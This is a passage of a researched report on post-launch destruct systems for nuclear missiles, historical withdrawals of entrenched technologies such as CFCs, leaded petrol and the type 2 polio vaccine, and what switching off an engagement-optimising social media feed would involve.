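An LED light bulb uses about as much. The main expense would be launching the satellites and fitting receivers and antennas into the re-entry vehicles, the heat-resistant shells that carry the warheads.

### Proving that the warhead is gone

The simplest way to abort would be to send a command that disarms the warhead, which would then fall on its target without a nuclear explosion. But a disarmed warhead looks the same on radar as a live one, so the target country would have to trust the launching country's claim that it was harmless, during what looked like an attack. Its leaders might fire back before the warhead landed. Frankel therefore wanted a form of destruction that the target country could see for itself.

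Test missiles already carry explosives that can destroy them while their engines are burning. An abort this early would come before the missile appeared on the other country's radar, but the engines might burn out before anyone had detected the launch, judged it and sent the code. Frankel preferred to destroy the warhead in mid-course, high above the Earth. An ordinary explosive charge could do it, though a dishonest owner might stage a blast that left the warhead intact and on course. Setting off the warhead itself as a deliberately weak nuclear explosion would be more convincing, because satellites could detect the X-rays, which an ordinary explosive can't imitate. However, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in space.

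Cruise missiles are easier. The onboard computer could turn the missile towards open ocean and make it climb until radar could follow it.

In every case, the missile's owner would have to tell the other country immediately when and where to look. Frankel suggested building a hotline into the control centre and launching shared satellites, with each country's secret circuits in a separate package. Each side had a reason to help because it would be safer if the other could abort its missiles.

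Even a visible abort can come too late. Under the US timetable, the president must decide by about minute 17. If Russian leaders work to a similar deadline, an American abort at minute 20 would destroy the warhead after they had ordered a response. An abort is therefore useful for only part of the flight, and with a submarine missile that lands after 15 minutes, there may be hardly any time for one.

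### Could an enemy guess or steal the code?

The same device that lets an owner destroy a missile might let an enemy destroy it. The simplest attack would be to broadcast guesses. A 32-bit code has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, and a computer could run through them quickly. Frankel's defence was to have the receiver accept only a few attempts. If it accepted 100, the chance of a correct guess would be

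100 ÷ 4,294,967,296 ≈ 1 in 43 million.

If 1,000 warheads each had a different code, an enemy that tried 100 guesses on each would have about a 1 in 43,000 chance of destroying even one.

Theft of the codes is a more serious danger. Frankel wanted to change them regularly, which meant sending each new code from the missile to a control centre. To protect it on the way, he used a "one-time pad", a random key that both ends hold in advance and use only once. In his six-digit illustration, the code is 011010 and the key is 110110. The sender compares them digit by digit, writing 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, and transmits the result, 010011. The control centre compares this with its copy of the key in the same way and gets 011010. An eavesdropper who has only 010011 learns nothing about the code, however fast their computer, because every possible six-digit code has a key that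 would produce 010011.

The pad protects the codes during transmission, but a spy could still copy them at either end. A spy at one missile field would get the codes for only a small part of the force. Command centres higher up would hold more, so Frankel proposed storing the codes in several separate places. He also proposed splitting each code so that, for instance, any three of five pieces could rebuild it. He accepted that no arrangement could eliminate the risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, told him that this might not be good enough: "The President would want to be told that there is no risk."

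### Switching the abort off in wartime

Frankel answered Bundy by proposing a second code, a "disable code" that would make the missiles ignore any destruct command. The abort would be ready to work in peacetime and during a crisis. Once the government had irrevocably decided to attack, it could send the disable code, and nobody could reverse this by radio. Stolen destruct codes would then be useless to an enemy. Senior commanders might keep the disable codes to themselves even after delegating launch authority, so that they could still abort a launch caused by a subordinate's misunderstanding.

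This applies to deliberate retaliation, but Frankel made an exception for launch on warning. A president who fires on a warning that might be false would want to keep the abort system working until someone had checked the warning.

| Situation | State of the abort | What an enemy could do with a stolen code |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental or unauthorised launch | On | Destroy a missile that its owner also wants destroyed |
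| Retaliation after confirmed nuclear explosions | Off | Nothing |
| Launch on warning | On until the warning is confirmed | Destroy missiles that the president meant to use |

So the remaining danger is limited to launch on warning, and an enemy would have to steal many codes to gain much. But a false warning is one of the cases in which an abort would be most useful. Disabling the abort sooner would protect the missiles from an enemy with stolen codes, but it would also take away the president's chance to stop a mistaken attack.

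### Faulty parts and bolder leaders

Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they were very uneasy about the device, mainly because it would add complexity and might make the missiles less reliable. How much this matters depends on the kind of fault. If receivers failed independently and 1 in 1,000 destroyed its missile by mistake, a force of 400 missiles would lose less than one on average. A design flaw shared by every receiver could disable all 400 at once, perhaps without anyone discovering it before a war. Frankel replied that the commanders disliked coded locks even more. A lock can prevent a captain from firing, while an abort acts only after launch. He thought the Navy might accept aborts even though it had refused locks, which would be much cheaper.

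The ability to abort could also make leaders readier to launch. A president who fired silo missiles on warning would gain about 20 minutes to find out whether the attack was real. Supporters of launch on warning might welcome this, because an enemy would find the threat to launch easier to believe and might be less inclined to strike first. But a leader might also launch missiles to frighten an opponent, intending to cancel at the last moment. Frankel called this playing "chicken" and thought it unlikely, given the previous 40 years of nuclear history.

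That reply is weak, since no leader in those 40 years had a missile that could be cancelled. Bombers, which can be recalled, are a closer comparison, and commanders readied them during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. An abort that works half the time brings no benefit if it makes leaders twice as likely to launch by mistake, because the same number of missiles gets through. The country under attack also can't tell whether the country that launched the missile intends to cancel it.

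### Sam Nunn and the 1992 review

Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, supported the idea. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990), he wanted both superpowers to re-examine their safeguards against accidental and unauthorised launches. As a first step, he asked the Pentagon to overrule the armed services and develop ways to destroy or call back missiles in flight. The Air Force and the Navy objected that an adversary could use these mechanisms to neutralise an American strike. Nunn answered that a country trying to build a missile shield in space ought to be able to build a secure link to its own missiles. But Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who supported the review, said it was still unclear whether anyone could build such a device "without compromising the security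 of the system".

Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, set up a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. It reported in 1992, but most of its findings are still secret. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that Nunn later co-founded, describes the unclassified parts in its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). One study group examined post-launch destruct for long-range missiles on land and at sea, cruise missiles, short-range missiles and bombs. It identified five options: "passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source".

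The summary doesn't explain these names. "Active destruct" sounds like Frankel's design, and "active enable" is presumably a weapon that works only if it receives a further signal after launch, like positive control for bombers. If an enemy jammed the radio link, a missile that needed an enable signal would never go off, so the enemy could defeat it without knowing any code. That design gives up some of the "always" required of nuclear forces. A missile with active destruct would continue to its target if jammed, and its owner could no longer abort it, which gives up some of the "never".

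The committee's recommendation on post-launch destruct is not public. The committee also considered coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea. Frankel had expected the Navy to accept a post-launch abort more readily than the locks, but the Pentagon later fitted its missile submarines with locks instead.

### A new proposal for old missiles

Nunn kept returning to the subject. In 2001, according to *Strategic Weapons* (Cole, 2001), he argued that self-destruct devices on American, Russian and other missiles would protect against accidental and unauthorised launches better and more cheaply than missile defences.

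The most detailed recent proposal for aborting a launched missile is *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (2024), by John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company. They trace opposition to the idea back to General Thomas Power, an early head of the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. Power warned that enemy agents who learned how a recall mechanism worked could "dud" the weapon. His command put remotely controlled explosives on missiles for flight tests but refused to put them on operational ones. Allen and Levin argue that this fear is out of date because engineers can now secure a radio channel far better.

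One proposal is a one-way link through which the president could send an abort command. For about five minutes after launch, while the engines burn, the signal could reach the missile from the ground, a ship or a satellite. Contact would remain possible for another 20 to 25 minutes as the missile coasted through space. When the warhead re-entered the atmosphere, a layer of electrically charged gas would form around it and block radio waves, leaving at most a few seconds to reach it before detonation. Even at about 50 bits a second, the rate navigation satellites use, sending one of Frankel's 32-bit codes would take less than a second.

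The military would program the codes just before launch, which would leave a spy little time to steal them. Allen and Levin want the Pentagon to include the system in Sentinel, its estimated $140 billion programme to replace the Minuteman III missiles.

Their argument is stronger against interception and guessing than against sabotage. They acknowledge that the scheme depends on electronics that nobody has tampered with, and point to the secure chip plant at Sandia National Laboratories and to newer protections in chip design. A hidden flaw in a chip would still worry a cautious general more than a stolen code, because each code belongs to one missile, while the same chip might be in all of them. One way to limit the damage would be to fit the abort only to silo missiles, which are the ones a president might launch on warning. About half of the active US arsenal is on submarines, which could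 retaliate even if an enemy found a way to trigger every abort on land.

Allen and Levin also count disarming the warhead, even during its descent, as a possible abort. That might save a city, but it would not reassure leaders who had seen the missile coming and already fired back. Frankel's question of how to prove an abort to the other side therefore still needs an answer, which better encryption doesn't provide.

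### The review that ended in 2024

Moniz and Nunn (2021) called for another fail-safe review in *Biden should do more to prevent the accidental launch of nuclear weapons*. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, runs NTI with Nunn. They suggested certifying the safety of nuclear systems at least every two years and listed post-launch destruct as an option the United States might adopt "for the first time".

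The following month, Congress ordered an independent study of the "safety, security, and reliability" of nuclear systems, to be conducted in a similar way to Kirkpatrick's (quoted in Andreasen, 2024, *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*). Shortly before the results were due, Andreasen, a former National Security Council official, still included post-launch destruct among the possible safeguards.

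The review finished in 2024, and Congress received a briefing, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. No public account of its findings shows whether the reviewers considered or recommended an abort system. NTI's current examples of fail-safe measures include coded locks, physical safety switches and the rule that no one person can launch a weapon, but not post-launch destruct. Its campaign has also widened to other countries. The European Leadership Network and a partner organisation in the Asia-Pacific have held workshops with non-governmental groups from China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. In its latest appeal, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), NTI asks governments to examine how AI tools could affect warning, targeting and advice to leaders.

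Range safety officers have long been able to destroy missiles by radio, so the basic engineering has never been the main obstacle. From General Power to the Air Force and Navy of 1990, the military's recorded objection was that an enemy might use the abort. The history of coded locks supports this explanation. A lock also adds parts and can block a launch that the president wants, but an enemy can't use it to bring down a missile in flight. The Pentagon accepted locks despite decades of resistance from the Navy, but as far as anyone outside can tell, it never accepted the abort. The classified part of the 1992 report may contain other reasons.

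## Which entrenched technologies have been withdrawn, and what made it possible?

Governments have dismantled tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, although no country has publicly fitted its armed missiles with a way to abort them in flight. Governments have also ended nearly all production of a family of refrigerant gases, taken lead out of petrol for cars, and recalled a vaccine from 155 countries and territories in about two weeks. These withdrawals did not always end the harm, and the harm grew after the vaccine recall.

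Declining to build a technology is usually easier than withdrawing one. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists dozens of abandoned projects, including nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet internet and a 10-gigaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller. States also gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered, nearly always before they had a weapon. These projects had no customers to win over and no copies to collect, and lock-in had barely begun. They are good evidence that governments can hold back, but weak evidence about whether anyone can withdraw a technology already in use.

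### Dismantling nuclear arsenals

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six bombs and an unfinished seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in early 1990. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the white government was preparing to share power. Engineers finished the work in about 18 months.

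De Klerk waited until March 1993 to announce that the bombs had existed, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had to verify a dismantling they had not watched. They used the enrichment plant's operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium it should have produced, and compared the result with the stock they could measure. Each bomb had used about 55 kilograms, so an error of that size could have hidden one. The inspectors also interviewed staff and watched workers seal two test shafts in the Kalahari. They found no sign that uranium was missing.

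The South African government kept the uranium from its nuclear programme, and people were still using the skills from it years later. In 2004 South African police found equipment built for a Libyan uranium enrichment plant at a factory south of Johannesburg. Some of the people involved had worked on or supplied that programme.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. More than 3,000 long-range warheads were on their territory, about 1,900 of them in Ukraine. Moscow still controlled the launch codes, which made the weapons less useful to the new governments. The United States helped pay to destroy missiles and silos, and Russia supplied Ukraine with reactor fuel in exchange for the uranium in the warheads. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect the three countries' borders. By November 1996 the three countries had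 sent all the warheads to Russia.

The weapons removal worked. But Russia broke its promise to Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022, so the next government asked to give up nuclear weapons has reason to doubt such assurances. In 2023 Russia and Belarus announced that Russian nuclear weapons were back in Belarus.

The largest reductions came in the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today. Treaties mostly limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, because satellites can photograph a dismantled bomber and inspectors can count the warheads on a missile. New START, the last of these treaties, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 18 inspections a year. It did not limit warheads in storage. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

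Nothing has replaced New START since it expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, found that the US and Russian governments were holding no talks. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

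*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), from a Russian state outlet, reports that the presidents of Russia, China and the United States met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That agreement is much weaker than a limit on warheads.

The United States or Russia could now take warheads out of storage and put them back on missiles. Reversing some of the earlier reductions would be much harder. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations. Anyone who wanted to use it in weapons would have to enrich it again.

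### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons can in one sense be uninvented, which opponents of disarmament often deny. Textbook physics will survive, but weapons design also needs tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, as with riding a bicycle. If designers retire without training successors, their skill will be lost when they die, and a later government would have to repeat much of the original invention.

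*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* sets out the two sociologists' evidence for newspaper readers. Some physicists had expected designing the first bomb to be almost trivial once they had the material, but the Los Alamos laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet scientists trying to copy it had Stalin's full support but still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the original project. In the 1990s American designers insisted that their computer programs, some with a million lines of code, did not replace human judgement, and only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained.

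Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union, devastated by the war, spent much of the four years producing plutonium. This makes the Soviet example weaker evidence, because nobody can say how much of the delay came from missing skills.

The loss of skill is easier to separate from other causes in a later American case. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified material used in submarine warheads, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, most of the experienced staff had left and the records were incomplete. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the new material did not work properly. They eventually discovered that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential. The original workers had never known this. Production resumed in 2008, after years of delay.

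The government recovered the skill, though, and other evidence suggests that newcomers can get surprisingly far. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment at the Livermore laboratory in the 1960s. Officials chose three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design and asked them to design a credible bomb using only unclassified information. They finished in less than three years, and laboratory experts judged that the design would probably have worked. The physicists did not have to make plutonium or machine any parts, the tasks where tacit knowledge matters most. But MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

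Even a partial loss of skill would help inspectors, because they would have much longer to notice rebuilding if it took five years instead of six months. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of taking apart a weapons complex. Governments would also have to dismantle its materials and institutions, and change what the weapons mean to the people who want them.

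### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that companies used from the 1930s in refrigerators, and later in spray cans, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. Their stability made them safe indoors, but it also lets them last for years as they drift into the upper atmosphere, where strong sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light. Because the chlorine survives each reaction, one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

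The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this danger in 1974. Several countries restricted CFCs in spray cans, but use in other products kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Industrial countries first promised to halve their CFC use within about a decade. As the evidence and the substitutes improved, governments agreed to a full phase-out, by 1996 for industrial countries and by 2010 for developing ones.

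Only a few dozen companies made CFCs, and DuPont, an American one, made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont had resisted controls for years but backed an international limit in 1986. It had already researched substitutes, and a worldwide rule would bind its competitors too. The first replacements still contained some chlorine but mostly broke down before reaching the ozone layer. Later ones contained none. Many of these were powerful greenhouse gases, however, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well. Some electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards with water, or not clean them at all.

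If only a few countries had phased out CFCs, production might have moved elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol's members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to stop buying non-members' refrigerators and other goods that contained CFCs, so a country that stayed out would lose supplies and customers. A fund paid the extra cost of switching for poorer countries. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

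Some producers broke the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration found that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell sharply after the Chinese government acted. The illegal production took about five years to detect, but it could not stay hidden indefinitely because the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample.

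The damage lasts far longer than production. If a gas has an average atmospheric lifetime of L years, the share left after t years is

e^(−t/L).

CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 50 years and CFC-12 about 100, so about 37 percent of the CFC-11 and 61 percent of the CFC-12 released in a given year is still in the air 50 years later. Old refrigerators and foam also still leak CFCs. Scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066, more than fifty years after the deadline for developing countries to phase out CFCs.

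### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, the chemist who helped develop CFCs, had earlier found that tetraethyl lead prevents fuel in car engines from igniting at the wrong moment, a problem called "knocking". American filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923. Lead damages children's brains even at low doses, but the withdrawal began partly because lead also ruins catalytic converters, which American carmakers started fitting in 1975 to meet limits on other pollutants.

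New cars therefore needed unleaded petrol, and filling stations had to stock it. As drivers replaced their old cars, demand for leaded petrol fell, which gradually undid the lock-in. Refiners could replace the lead at modest cost by processing petrol further or adding other ingredients. In the mid-1980s US regulators cut the lead allowed in the remaining leaded petrol by about 90 percent. They let refineries trade their allowances, so those that could cut lead cheaply did so first and sold their spare allowances to the others. A complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996.

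Other countries took much longer. More than 100 still sold leaded petrol in 2002, when the United Nations began a campaign to end its use. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped by the start of 2006, and Algeria, the last country to stop, did so in July 2021. By the end, only one company, Innospec, still made the additive, at a plant in England. It pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to protect its sales. A phase-out is easier to police when there are few producers, but the last producer profits from delay.

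Officials could check compliance by testing the fuel, which was cheap to do. Average lead levels in American children's blood have fallen by more than 90 percent since the late 1970s, though removing lead from paint and food cans also helped. Lead from exhausts doesn't decay, so it remains in roadside soil and in the bones of people who were exposed to it growing up. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

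### The 2016 polio vaccine switch

Oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus. The vaccine is cheap and needs no injection, and the virus can spread from a vaccinated child to others and protect them too. But where many children are unvaccinated, the weakened virus can pass between them for months, regain the ability to paralyse, and start a polio outbreak.

The usual oral polio vaccine protected against three types of the virus. Wild type 2 had not appeared since 1999, but the type 2 ingredient was causing over 90 percent of the cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks, according to *OPV Cessation* by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the international partnership that runs the eradication campaign. The vaccine also directly paralysed 200 to 400 recipients or close contacts a year, and type 2 accounted for up to 38 percent of those cases. Continuing to use the type 2 ingredient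 seemed to do more harm than good.

Countries had to stop using the type 2 oral polio vaccine at the same time, because vaccine virus from a country that continued could spread to a neighbour where children no longer had protection. In April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the three-type oral vaccine with one that left out type 2. Clinics had to hand over their old stock for destruction. As a fallback, 126 countries had to add at least one dose of injected vaccine, which contains killed virus and can't start an outbreak. The injected vaccine protects the child from paralysis but does less to stop the virus from spreading.

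GPEI at first celebrated the switch, in *Study shows “the switch” was a success, but challenges remain*. Eight years later it published an evaluation it had commissioned from two outside experts. Molodecky and Sutter (2024) concluded in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* that the "switch was a failure". From January 2010 to April 2016, vaccine-derived type 2 virus had caused 318 cases in 15 countries, or about 50 a year. In the eight years after the switch, it paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, or about 410 a year. Fighting the outbreaks cost more than $1.8 billion.

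The recall looked successful for the first two years, with outbreaks in only four countries. Cases then rose from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth and more than 1,000 in the fifth. The World Health Organization has recorded fewer cases in more recent years, with 687 in 2022 (WHO (2025)), then 396 in 2023, 448 in 2024, 228 in 2025 and 80 in 2026 up to 11 August (WHO (2026)). The 2026 figure will rise, because cases usually take about two months to reach the records.

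The recall prevented some direct injuries from the vaccine. If type 2 had caused 38 percent of 400 such cases a year, the recall would have prevented about 150 a year, or 1,200 over eight years. But the outbreaks paralysed about 2,900 more children than they would have at the earlier rate (3,300 − 8 × 50). Outbreak cases might have risen without the recall, since countries were planning fewer vaccination campaigns, but they would have had to rise a long way for the recall to have been worthwhile.

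The main difficulty was that stopping a type 2 outbreak required the same ingredient that countries had just recalled. Health workers used type 2 vaccine from an emergency stockpile. The vaccine protected the children they reached but could start new outbreaks among those they missed. After the switch, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 26 separate outbreak strains, 22 of which came from type 2 vaccine used within the country.

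Large, fast campaigns could break this cycle, as they did early on in Pakistan and Syria. Elsewhere, campaigns were often too small or too late. In the fourth year, 42 percent of detections were outside the area recent campaigns had covered. Planners had expected three outbreaks in the first year and fewer after that, so they cut the planned stockpile from 750 million doses to 519 million. Manufacturers had already stopped making the bulk vaccine. Cases rose more than sixfold between the third and fourth years, but health workers used about 110 million doses in each year.

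GPEI had also gone ahead without meeting its own conditions. It had secured only about half of the injected vaccine it needed. Angola, which officials considered lower risk, got the vaccine late and then had 141 cases in less than a year. In Egypt, where routine vaccination reached over 95 percent of children, type 2 virus circulated for about two years without paralysing anyone.

Old vaccine also stayed on shelves because most countries checked fewer than 30 percent of their clinics. A draft annex, GPEI (2024), called leftover stock "key to overall failure". The final evaluation treats it as a smaller problem, and the evidence supports this, because nearly all the outbreaks began where health workers had recently used type 2 vaccine on purpose. Pakistan's 2019 outbreak is the most likely exception.

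Nobody had planned how to reverse the switch or defined in advance what would count as failure. The old vaccine was hard to bring back because production had ended and the rules on handling type 2 virus were strict. The formal evaluation began only in 2023. Molodecky and Sutter think a review after two or three years could have led to corrections before the virus became established.

Before the remaining oral vaccine is eventually withdrawn, they want GPEI to show that it can end outbreaks within six months. They would also keep manufacturers producing for at least five years afterwards and consider withdrawing the vaccine region by region. A mistake would do more harm next time, because type 1 paralyses about one in 200 people it infects, against one in 2,000 for type 2.

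Health workers now mostly use a newer type 2 vaccine that is less likely to revert, although by May 2024 it too had started at least 15 outbreaks. Ten years after the recall, production of type 2 oral vaccine is growing. In February 2026 an Indian company won approval to make the newer version and expected to produce 600 million doses a year, according to GPEI's *Polio News* (2026).

### Which conditions recur?

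| Case | Substitute | Producers | Detecting cheating | Time taken | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's weapons | Less needed as threats receded | One state programme | Hard after the fact; inspectors rebuilt the uranium accounts | About 18 months | Uranium and skills |
| Soviet weapons in three new states | Payment and security promises | None; Moscow had made the weapons | Fairly easy for missiles and silos | About 5 years | The warheads, in Russia |
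| US and Russian reductions | A smaller arsenal that still deters | Two states | Easy for missiles, hard for stored warheads | About 40 years, unfinished | Over 10,000 warheads and no treaty limit |
| CFCs | Partly ready in 1987, better later | A few dozen companies | Easy in air samples, slow to trace | 23 years from the treaty | Gas in the air and in old equipment |
| Leaded petrol | Available at modest cost | Few, and finally one | Easy with a fuel test | 46 years from the first converters | Lead in soil and bones; aircraft fuel |
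| Type 2 oral vaccine | Half the injected doses needed | A small group of manufacturers | Hard; unchecked clinics and silent spread | About two weeks | Circulating virus and renewed production |

Technologies that were successfully withdrawn usually had an acceptable substitute and few producers, and outsiders could check compliance without trusting the owner. The people who would lose most also received compensation, such as the reactor fuel supplied to Ukraine and payments from the CFC fund. Speed mattered less. The fastest withdrawal in the table had the worst result, while the CFC phase-out gave governments time to tighten the rules as substitutes improved.

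These conditions do not guarantee withdrawal. Asbestos has substitutes for most uses, a few countries mine nearly all of it, and laboratories can identify its fibres under a microscope. Dozens of countries have banned it, but mines still produce more than a million tonnes a year. Only one company makes the lead additive for aircraft fuel, and the fuel is easy to test, but leaded fuel has survived because a substitute that suits every engine took decades to develop.

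Six cases are also too few to separate the effects of the five conditions. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of them. The list includes only cases where a withdrawal took place, so it leaves out attempts that collapsed early. Maas warns of the opposite bias when people judge restraint in general, because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and forget the ones that nobody built.

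A ready substitute makes a ban easier, but companies also develop substitutes because they expect a ban. DuPont cut back its search for CFC replacements in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and expanded it again once controls were coming. Governments that waited for a perfect substitute before restricting CFCs might have waited much longer for one.

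## What can be switched off in an engagement-optimising feed, and what happens then?

A company that runs a social media feed can replace the software that ranks the posts for every user within hours, because the software runs on its own servers. This seems easier than withdrawing CFCs, which were already inside millions of refrigerators when DuPont stopped making them. Researchers have tested the effects of switching off parts of a feed, or a whole account, by doing so for some users and comparing them with others. Their results suggest that some effects of the ranking remain after it is switched off.

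### How a feed ranks posts

An engagement-optimising feed selects posts by predicting what will keep people reacting or returning. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains the steps. When someone opens the app, the software gathers a few hundred candidate posts from accounts the person follows and often from strangers. A model estimates the chance that the person will like, share or comment on each post, mainly from how similar users reacted to similar posts. The software multiplies each chance by a weight that engineers have chosen, adds up the results for each post, and ranks the posts from highest total to lowest. It also records how the person responds, and engineers retrain the model on those records.

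Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15. Post A, a photo of a friend's dog, has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a comment. Post B, a provocative political remark, has a 4 percent chance of each. Their scores are

A: 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.25

B: 0.04 × 1 + 0.04 × 15 = 0.64.

The political remark ranks first. If a comment counted the same as a like, the dog post would rank first instead, with a score of 0.11 to 0.08. The two posts tie when a comment counts as two likes, and the political remark leads at any higher weight. Cutting the comment weight from 15 to 3 would therefore lower both scores without changing the order.

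Real weights can be just as lopsided. In 2018 Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. Its staff then realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight for comments high. Narayanan suspects that this fix also backfired, because divisive posts reliably attract comments.

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the 2026 version, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5. With those weights the political remark would still win, by 0.22 to 0.10. The blog also explains that the weights multiply predicted chances, not counts of what people have done. So the weight of −234 for a report to the moderators does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes, although some people have read it that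 way. If the model predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance that a particular viewer will report a post, the post's score for that viewer falls by only 0.0234.

### Five things to switch off

Someone who wants to "switch off the algorithm" could mean anything from changing one number to closing the company's whole service.

| What stops | Who can stop it | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | The company's engineers | Minutes after they release the change | Prediction and ranking |
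| A feature such as autoplay or notifications | A user, if there is a setting, or the company for everyone | Seconds for one user, a software update for all | The feed itself |
| Personalised ranking | A user, if the app offers a chronological feed, or the company for everyone | Seconds for one user, hours or days for all | Posting, following and data collection |
| One account | The user or the company | Minutes | The service, for everyone else |
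| The whole service | The company, or a government that can compel it | Hours once the company acts, but often years if it fights in court | Rival services |

Changing a ranking weight is the quickest way to alter the feed for everyone, but the result is hard to predict. In a simulation by Narayanan, cutting users' chance of seeing a post by 10 percent barely affected its reach, but a 20 percent cut reduced its reach tenfold. Each person who shares a post gives others a chance to share it, so a slightly larger cut can stop the post from spreading further.

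Only the company can change the weights in its feed's ranking formula, and it may be unwilling to keep a change that reduces use. Around the start of 2021, Facebook trained a model to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world" and ranked those posts lower. The model worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. Publishing the code doesn't give outsiders control over the weights. When Twitter released its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that the code could not show what effect a change would have. Only the company could know that, and only if it had tested the change.

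Users can avoid the ranked feed themselves if the platform offers an alternative. In 2023, X users could choose between a "For you" tab, ranked by an algorithm, and a "Following" tab, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The ranked feed was the default, and about three quarters of the active users in one large American sample were using it.

### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

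A chronological feed is the obvious fallback when a company switches off personalised ranking, because it is simple and platforms used it before. It works less well now that feeds contain so many more posts. By 2016, just before Instagram introduced its ranking algorithm, users were missing 70 percent of the posts in their feeds. Busy users still miss most posts in a chronological feed, but they miss the older ones rather than those predicted to be dull. Chronological order also favours people who post often.

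The largest test took place during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and their colleagues worked with Meta to give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the normal one. Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and could not block the findings. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) summarises the results.

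People with the chronological feed used the platforms less. Participants with the normal feed spent 73 percent more time on them each day than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more, so the switch cut their time by about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). A news story, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), reported that about 40,000 volunteers took part and that the chronological group spent around half as much time, but in the project's own figures only the extra time above the national average roughly halved.

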